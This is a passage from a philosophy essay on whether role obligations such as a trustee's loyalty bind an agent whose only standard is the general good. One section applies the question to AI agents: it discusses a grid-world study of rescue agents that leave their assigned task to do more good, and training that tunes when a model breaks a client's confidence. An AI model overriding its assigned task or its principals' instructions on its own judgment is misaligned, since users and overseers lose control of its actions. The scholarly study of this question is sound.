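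Disclosure to outsiders is more drastic than objecting or resigning, since nobody can take it back and it may break a duty of confidence. It is easiest to defend when the principal is endangering someone and has ignored a private warning. The beneficiary has done neither. If the trustee published his bank balance to shame him into donating, she would wrong him in another way.

### Artificial agents

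Legal scholars have begun to apply the law of agency to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods the agent may use, or when it should report back and ask for consent.

Kolt treats loyalty as one of several old problems of agency that AI agents raise again, along with unequal information, the scope of an agent's authority, and delegation. People who employ human agents can reward them, watch them and take them to court. Kolt doubts that these methods will work as well on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a very large scale.

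Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are less worried because they think engineers can restrict software in ways the law cannot restrict people. For example, the interfaces an AI agent uses to reach a bank or a shop can limit what it can do there. Like a second signature on the trustee's payments, such a limit works whether or not the agent is loyal.

But Desai and Riedl also find that duties of loyalty and rules about conflicts of interest are missing from current computer science, and argue that developers should use them in training AI agents. They quote a standard textbook definition of a rational agent as one that selects the action expected to maximise its performance measure. If that measure were the general good, the definition would describe the agent in this debate, and it would not require the agent to be loyal to any particular user.

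In *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, Asscher and Musolesi (2026) argue that most work on AI ethics assumes one general set of values, although people already use the same model as a translator, a legal adviser and a source of medical advice. Each of these professions has its own ethics, and its members disagree about what those ethics require. Asscher and Musolesi do not say whether a model's designers should put general ethics first whenever the two conflict, put professional ethics first, or look for some balance between them.

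They propose finding a model's balance by testing it on a series of similar cases. Suppose a model acting as a legal adviser learns in confidence that its client may hurt someone. One model might break the confidence only if the threat is imminent, while another might do so for a vaguer threat. By raising the threat in small steps, an evaluator can find the point at which each model discloses it. Developers could then move that point by further training, using the reward

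R_total = αR_prof − βD_KL(π‖π_ref)

Here R_prof rewards the professional conduct the developers want, and D_KL measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. The numbers α and β set the weight of each.

This method can locate and move a threshold, but someone still has to decide where it should be, as Asscher and Musolesi acknowledge. The threshold also doesn't show why the model keeps a confidence. A model that weighs the harms in each case might disclose at the same point as one that treats confidentiality as binding except in emergencies. An evaluator could try to tell them apart by varying whether anyone would learn of the disclosure, since secrecy would remove much of the harm that the first model weighs.

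Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, tested what happens when an artificial agent is allowed to depart from its task to do more good. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims, five hazard zones and a safe haven. A user assigns the vehicle one victim to rescue. Each victim has a deadline of 45 units of time, and the vehicle can carry two people at once. It can enter a hazard zone, but doing so breaks a rule.

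The experiment compared five agents on the same 1,000 random scenarios. In one version, entering a hazard square also took five extra units of time. The table gives results for the other version, in which it took no extra time.

| Agent | Makes detours for other victims | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
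| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time. It rescued the assigned victim about 30 percentage points more often than the utilitarian-deontic agent did. It also rescued more people on average, 1.54 per scenario against 1.36. With the time penalty, the dutiful agent again completed about 81 per cent of its assigned rescues and rescued the most people on average of the five agents.

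The utilitarian agents in this simulation are short-sighted, so it doesn't show that keeping commitments does more good than pursuing the good directly. They award themselves 50 points for picking up a victim and lose one point for each unit of time, so a nearby victim nearly always seems worth a detour. Their calculation stops at that pickup and leaves out anyone who dies later because of the delay. The dutiful agent does better partly because its rule makes it look further ahead. It is also allowed only one detour per mission, a limit that the utilitarian-deontic agent does not have, so some of the difference may come from that limit and not from the commitment.

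The results therefore support the argument from fallible judgement, because an agent that calculates badly can do more good by sticking to its task. They do not show that an agent that calculates well is obliged to stick to its task. To test that, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues would need a utilitarian agent that foresees every death, and scenarios in which it can save two strangers only by abandoning the victim it was assigned. In those scenarios, the dutiful agent would save one person and the utilitarian agent would save two.

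## Role obligations that do not rest on the general good

An agent who serves only the general good might try to count the obligations of her role as part of that good. Keeping a trust may be good in itself, as many people think knowledge is, whether or not it makes anyone happier. If each breach of trust counts as a loss of 20 units, diverting the tenth yields 95 instead of 115, and leaving the fund alone is 5 units better. Secrecy makes no difference, because an undiscovered breach counts as the same loss.

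### Faithfulness as one more good

The general good is how well things go for everyone affected, so the trustee has to say who loses those 20 units. The beneficiary is the natural candidate. In *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, Lovett (2025) imagines taking someone's barbecue equipment at a campsite while he is away for the day and returning it before he notices. Lovett thinks this still harms the owner, because people have an interest in controlling their own things.

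The trustee could say the same about money missing from a fund. But the beneficiary's 10 units already include everything he loses, and if the figure were higher, the clinic would only have to do more good to outweigh it.

Or she may say that a breach is bad even though it is bad for nobody. The general good is then no longer her only standard, but her new standard is still impartial if everyone's breaches count the same. Suppose two other trustees owe money to a violent lender, and each will pay him out of a client's fund unless our trustee pays him out of her beneficiary's fund. Her beneficiary would lose 20 units if she paid, the two clients would lose 10 each if she didn't, and all other effects are equal. Her new standard then has the awkward result that she should commit one breach to prevent two.

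| | She breaks her trust | She keeps her trust |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to beneficiaries | 20 | 20 |
| Breaches of trust | 1 | 2 |
| Total loss if every breach counts 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total loss if her own breach counts 50 and other people's count 20 | 70 | 60 |

If every breach counts the same, a trustee ought to break her trust when doing so would prevent two other breaches, because one breach is better than two. Most people who think she is bound by her trust would find this strange, because they think she owes something to her beneficiary, not that she should minimize breaches in her profession.

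She can avoid this result by counting her own breach as worse than other people's. Philosophers call this kind of value agent-relative because it varies with the person acting. She then ought to keep her trust, but each trustee now ranks the outcomes differently. For one of her colleagues, whose own breach counts 50, the total loss is 90 if she keeps her trust and 40 if she breaks it. He should therefore hope that she breaks it, even though she ought not to. Unlike agents who serve only the general good, the three trustees no longer share an aim.

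Giving extra weight to a trustee's own breaches doesn't explain her obligation when all the breaches would be hers. Suppose she knows that she will give in to the lender next year and raid two funds, whose beneficiaries will lose 10 units each, unless she raids one fund today, for a loss of 20. If each breach adds 50 units to the loss, the total is 70 if she breaks the trust today and 120 if she keeps it, so on this view she ought to break it. A defender could add that today's breach counts more than next year's, but he would then be choosing the weights to fit the obligation, so they could not explain it.

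Even giving reasons the right weights might not be enough to establish an obligation. Schroeder (2010), in *You Don't Have to Do What's Best!*, discusses Thomas Nagel's view that you should not twist a child's arm to help your injured friends, because from your own point of view the reasons against hurting the child are stronger. Schroeder argues that this would make twisting the arm very bad, but not necessarily forbidden. Calling an act forbidden rules it out for anyone who wants to act morally, and we need a further principle to show that an act is forbidden because it is very bad.

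Sometimes you should choose an option that you know is not the best. In Schroeder's example, a hurricane is approaching 26 islands and your rescue boat can reach only one in time. You know that 99 people are on island A and that 100 are on one of the other 25 islands, but not which one. You should obviously go to A, even though you know that it is not the best act. The example is a problem for the principle that it is irrational to choose an option you know is worse, which seems obvious when you are choosing between two paints for your bedroom.

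Consequentialists can answer, as Jackson did about the doctor and the three drugs, that you should maximise expected value. Going to A saves 99 lives and going to any other island saves 4 on average. Schroeder replies that expected value has to depend on what the agent ought to believe. Pharmacists ought to know which drugs interact and people ought to remember their promises, but nobody has a duty to remember last Wednesday's lunch, even if the evidence for it is just as good. So calculating expected value already requires a duty about what to believe. Schroeder thinks that any attempt to explain this duty by its value, such as saying that it is useful for pharmacists to know about drugs, will leave another duty unexplained.

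None of this gives the trustee an obligation to the fund. She already knows everything relevant to her choice. If nobody has to do what is best, step 2 of the argument for deviating fails, but she is still free to pay the clinic or refuse it.

### Hardimon and Simmons

The alternative is to reject step 1, the sole standard, and say what else gives a role its force. Hardimon tried to do this in his 1994 article *Role Obligations*, which, according to the summary on PhilPeople, argues that such obligations are central to morality. His target was what he called the standard view. As Simmons reports it, that view says people acquire role obligations by signing on for a role, and that obligations attached to roles nobody chose are "extremely problematic, if they exist at all". Hardimon's case against it has four main steps:

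1. People have moral obligations as daughters, brothers and citizens, although they never signed on for these roles.
2. The standard view traces role obligations to signing on, so it can't explain these.
3. A role binds the people who hold it if they could accept it on reflection, that is, if they could step back from it and still judge it a good role to have.
4. So some roles bind people without their consent, and the force of these obligations comes from the roles themselves.

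On Hardimon's definition, the function of a role fixes what its holder owes, and he thought the standard view also missed this vital point about the roles people do choose. The trustee took on her role by signing the deed, but she must keep the beneficiary informed even if she never considered whether trustees have that duty.

Simmons replied in 1996 that a related version of the standard view is standard because it is true. His reply runs roughly as follows:

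1. Every institution has rules that assign duties, and this is as true of a gang as of a hospital.
2. The fact that a rule assigns someone a duty gives her no moral reason to do anything, unless some moral principle explains why the rule should matter to her.
3. The principles that can explain this, such as keeping agreements or doing one's fair share, are not rules of the institution.
4. So when a role obligation does have moral force, the force comes from outside the role.

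Simmons described the view Hardimon attacked as a very simple form of voluntarism, on which people have only the institutional obligations they freely promised or contracted to perform. Simmons's own argument does not require so narrow a view. He can accept that a daughter has obligations to her parents, as long as some general principle, perhaps one about gratitude, explains them. Simmons and Hardimon therefore disagree mostly about Hardimon's third step.

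That step is weaker than it looks. Suppose a village has a sensible custom of appointing a treasurer by lot, and it appoints our trustee while she is abroad. She could easily accept the role on reflection, but it is hard to believe that she now owes the villagers a year of bookkeeping. If she had voted for the custom or benefited from earlier treasurers' work, she would more plausibly owe it, but consent or fairness would then explain why. Besides, when we ask whether a role is a good one, we judge it by standards that the role didn't supply. So Simmons seems right about where the moral force comes from. Hardimon can still be right that the role supplies much of the content, since general principles of gratitude and fairness contain no rules about trust accounts.

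Unlike the reasons considered so far, consent gives the trustee a reason to keep the trust even when nobody would find out if she broke it and nobody would be worse off overall. Ross gave the same reason for keeping promises. Consent also binds a trustee who planned from the start to send money to the clinic, because he accepted the trust just as an honest trustee would, and his secret plan doesn't cancel his acceptance.

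Others have looked for a position between the two. In 2011 the philosopher Sciaraffa argued that people who identify with their roles gain meaning and self-determination by fulfilling them, and that identifying with a role, together with the principle of fair play, creates a moral duty to fulfil it. But Sciaraffa treats meaning and self-determination as parts of the agent's own well-being, so a consequentialist already counts them. A trustee who took the job for the fee also lacks them. *All Together Now* defends the more surprising view that, because a system of institutions is morally necessary, merely occupying a socially recognised role creates duties, though other considerations can defeat them. Simmons could point out that this necessity is an outside principle.

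### Dependence

Moreau thinks some role obligations arise from what an institution does to people, whether or not they consented. In her example, a commanding officer alone knows the details of her unit's mission, the terrain and how well prepared the enemy is, and her soldiers must obey her completely. Because the army has given her this power and made the soldiers depend on it, she owes them more care than she owes strangers. The US army and navy treat this duty as one a commander can't delegate, even if someone else is better placed to protect the soldiers.

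The duty doesn't depend on whether the army is fighting for a just cause. If she decides that the war is unjust, perhaps she ought to stop fighting, but she can't simply walk away. Moreau says that she must at least guide her soldiers to safety, leave them with whatever supplies she can and explain her decision. She may also have to help them and their families later.

The trustee has similar power. The deed gives her control of money meant for the beneficiary, and he can't easily check what she does with it. The certainty that nobody would find out weakened her reasons for leaving the fund alone when those reasons were about example, confidence and discovery. On an account based on dependence, it strengthens them, because he depends on her most completely when he could never catch her misusing the money.

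A consequentialist will object that the patients depend on her too, since they go without treatment unless she pays. But they would be in the same position if she had never become a trustee. The beneficiary is vulnerable to her because her office gave her power over his money, and she would now use that power against his interests.

Moreau also argues against what she calls reductive instrumentalism, the view that a role obligation binds only because of the value it adds to a valuable institution. On that view, the trustee would owe her faithfulness mainly to the institution of trusts and only indirectly to the beneficiary. The obligation would also lapse whenever the institution could survive without it. Wasserman made the same point about the Lake Pleasant lawyers. Moreau rejects instrumentalism because she is surer of the obligation than of the theory.

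Her account doesn't settle how much good would override the obligation. Someone could accept it and still think that 25 units against 10 is enough. But the trustee would then owe the beneficiary something for what she had taken. She might have to tell him and pay back the tenth out of her own salary. Under the sole standard, she would have to do this only if it did more good than anything else she could do with the money.

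### Fair shares

A second possible source is the settlor's wishes. Laura Valentini argues that people should follow social norms out of respect for those committed to them, as long as the commitments are authentic and morally permissible and following the norms isn't too burdensome. This might explain why the settlor's intentions matter. Lovett objects that if everyone in France were committed to Londoners playing rock-paper-scissors for seats on crowded buses, Londoners would have no duty to play. Whose commitments we must respect depends largely on existing norms. The settlor has a say over the fund because the practice of trusts gives him one, so we still need to know why that practice binds the trustee.

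Lovett's own answer starts from duties that people have together. If it takes five people to lift a log off a stranger, and exactly five are nearby, they have a collective duty to lift it. Societies have larger duties of this kind, such as seeing that children are well cared for. These are hard to fulfil, because people are selfish and don't know what everyone else is doing. But people readily absorb social norms, so setting up and maintaining good norms is often the most reliable way to fulfil a collective duty. Each person must then do her fair share to maintain them, which for Lovett means making the kind of sacrifice that would be enough if everyone made it.

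For trusts, the collective duty might be to protect people who can't look after their own property, and the norm is that trustees don't take the money for themselves. Lovett considers a tax cheat who is certain that nobody will catch him and whose cheating therefore does nothing to weaken the norm of paying taxes. He replies that a person's fair share is to internalise the norm, not just to act in ways that keep it going, and nobody who had internalised it would cheat in secret. Likewise, a trustee who had internalised the norm for trusts wouldn't secretly take the money.

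This argument again uses the hypothetical form of "What if everyone did that?", which a consequentialist who judges single acts couldn't use. Lovett can use it because he takes fairness to be a reason in its own right. Someone who doesn't will ask why the trustee should care about doing her share in a collective effort that will succeed just as well without her.

A harder case is a person who contributes far more than his share in some other way. Lovett imagines someone who spends all his money on a campaign to make people tip in restaurants but never tips. Lovett's fair share argument doesn't explain why this man must tip, which he admits is a weakness. He adds a separate argument, that people who hold others to a norm but exempt themselves put themselves above those others. This objection would apply to a trustee who teaches evening classes in strict honesty and secretly pays the clinic,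 but not to one who would happily let her colleagues do the same.

Lovett also has to explain why the beneficiary in particular could complain, since everyone who shares the collective duty is owed a fair share. He says we owe it to people not to act wrongly in ways that foreseeably harm them. A drunk driver wrongs everyone she endangers, but wrongs the person she hits more seriously. On this account, the diversion wrongs the beneficiary because it is unfair and he loses 10 units as a result. Moreau's account is more direct, because the trustee owed him her care from the start.

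Wells (2024) argues more modestly in *Just Doing My Job* that people have reasons to comply with the norms of their roles because of what those norms contribute to functioning social practices. These reasons remain even when compliance is morally wrong, so a person can face a real conflict between her role and what she morally ought to do. If Wells is right, the trustee has a reason to leave the fund alone even if consequentialists are right that she morally ought to pay the clinic. That reason may not be a moral one, and moral reasons may override it. An agent for whom the general good is the only source of reasons can't accept that a role provides even this kind of reason.

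Wells also defends people who say they were just doing their jobs. Many roles require people to set certain considerations aside, and someone who does so for good reasons may not realise that she is acting wrongly and may not deserve blame. This excuse fits a trustee who throws away begging letters unopened, but not the trustee in our example, who has read the letters she received.

### Roles that nobody should keep

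If the obligations of a role hold regardless of the overall consequences, then a guard in a death camp may be bound by his role just as a trustee is. A consequentialist can deny that the guard is bound, because his work does terrible harm.

Hardimon requires that people could accept the role on reflection. But people can reflect and still be wrong, and the executioner Sanson, in Applbaum's version, had many arguments for his office. If the test is whether the role really deserves acceptance, we need to know what makes a role good enough. Simmons faces a similar problem with consent, since agreeing to be a hired killer shouldn't create a duty to kill. He has suggested elsewhere that people can take on obligations even to unjust institutions, and must then weigh those obligations against other moral considerations. That seems reasonable for a clerk in an unjust government, but it is much harder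 to believe of the killer, who seems to have no obligation to weigh.

Moreau holds that a moral obligation must be consistent with the equal value of everyone's life, including the life of the person it binds. A guard ordered to starve prisoners therefore has no moral obligation to obey. Her argument from dependence also implies that his power over the prisoners gives him a duty to protect them.

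The test is less clear when a role mainly burdens the person who holds it. Moreau's example is the water-keeper among the Métis, an Indigenous people in Canada. Métis women have traditionally seen themselves as born into this role, which requires them to keep the community's water pure and to bear and raise its children. Moreau thinks the duty to have children is at most one that other considerations can override, and that it isn't a moral obligation at all where women lack health care or men carry no comparable burden. But she can't exclude every role that demands a great sacrifice, since being a parent often does, and she admits she doesn't know where to draw the line.

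Consequentialists can also claim to respect the equal value of everyone's life, and may say that the trustee fails to do so when she keeps money for one man that others need more. They take this respect to mean giving equal interests equal weight in a sum, while Moreau takes it to limit what a role can require. The trustee's role does not require her to treat anyone's life as worth less than the beneficiary's, only to refuse to give the patients his money.

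Lovett excludes norms that serve no serious moral goal. He counts a norm as good enough to bind people if its likely replacement would serve the goal less well. This test may let in too much. Suppose prison guards have a norm of slapping prisoners who talk back, and would beat them with clubs without it. The norm protects prisoners better than its replacement would, so it passes. Lovett could say that a guard must uphold only the part of the norm that forbids clubs, but then the test would have to apply to parts of norms, and he would need a way to divide them.

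Collins finds the duty to challenge bad instructions within the role itself, which offers a way to judge a role from within. This duty depends on distinguishing a role's fundamental demands, which come from the organisation's purpose, from the demands other people impose on whoever holds the role. For example, a citizen whose state taxes her to pay for an unjust war has a fundamental duty to contribute to just government, so her role requires her to protest, though perhaps not to withhold the tax.

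Even a company that exists only to make profits can take moral considerations into account, so Collins thinks it must respect moral limits and passes this duty on to its employees. Organisations that can't reason morally, perhaps including some criminal ones, create no genuine obligations for their members. Oddly, this view implies that a member of a gang that can reason morally would have a duty, as a gang member, to oppose its murders.

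Like the financial adviser, our trustee would have to object if she worked for a trust company that told her to trade the beneficiary's shares just to earn commission. The clinic's letter creates no such duty, because the purpose of the trust is to provide for the beneficiary. But Collins bases the presumption in favour of obeying an organisation partly on its members' limited knowledge. They can't see what everyone else is doing, and they often have good reason to think the organisation does good overall. The trustee knows exactly what her obedience will achieve this afternoon, so the presumption would need some other support in her case.

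Of these accounts, Wells's does least to exclude evil roles, because it allows that people can have good reasons to do what morality forbids. Wells could deny that a death camp is a functioning social practice in the relevant sense, but explaining why would require a moral standard. Wells does hold that people who take part in an unjust practice become responsible for changing it, and that they should focus on changing it even when they could make a greater difference elsewhere. An agent who serves only the general good would instead work wherever she could make the greatest difference.

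### Explaining the convictions away

All of these accounts rely on convictions about cases, such as the conviction that the officer can't just walk away from her soldiers. A consequentialist can reply, as Smart could about promises, that people feel bound by their roles because the feeling is useful. On this view, people would feel bound whether or not the obligations existed, so the feeling is not evidence that the obligations exist.

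Some of Lovett's own material supports this argument. He describes an experiment by Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello in which three-year-olds watched an adult, who never spoke to them, use a bat to push a block across a table into a gutter. When a puppet called Max got the block into the gutter by tilting the table instead, the children told him off. Lovett concludes that people absorb norms without reflecting on them, and notes that most people endorse the norms they grew up with. If children can come to think that tilting a table is wrong just by watching a stranger, the trustee may wonder how far to trust her conviction about secret diversions.

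Moreau's objections to instrumentalism don't fully answer this. She points out that we feel we owe these obligations to particular people, and that we don't think they lapse when the institution could do without them. But a consequentialist can explain these features too. A beneficiary is safer with a trustee who feels she owes him her loyalty, and safer still if she doesn't ask whether trusts in general would survive a breach.

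The consequentialist's argument is stronger than a bare claim that useful beliefs are suspect. It is also useful to believe that seven sheep are in the field when there are seven, and nobody doubts the belief for that reason. But we have to mention the seven sheep to explain why that belief is useful, whereas we can explain why scruples about trust money are useful by mentioning only what happens to trusts.

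But the same doubt applies to his own convictions, as with Korsgaard's lawyer. Caring about strangers is useful, and we can explain why without assuming that good results give anyone a reason. Moreau cites Samuel Scheffler's related point that we may be mistaken about particular values, but we can't treat a deeply entrenched part of human valuing as wholly misguided without giving up the attempt to explain what people value.

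The consequentialist may answer that evolution and upbringing mostly favour our own families and groups, so impartial concern is more likely to come from reasoning. This argument has some force, but it supports the belief that strangers' lives matter, which Ross and Moreau also hold. It is not evidence for the consequentialist's further claim that nothing except the general good matters.
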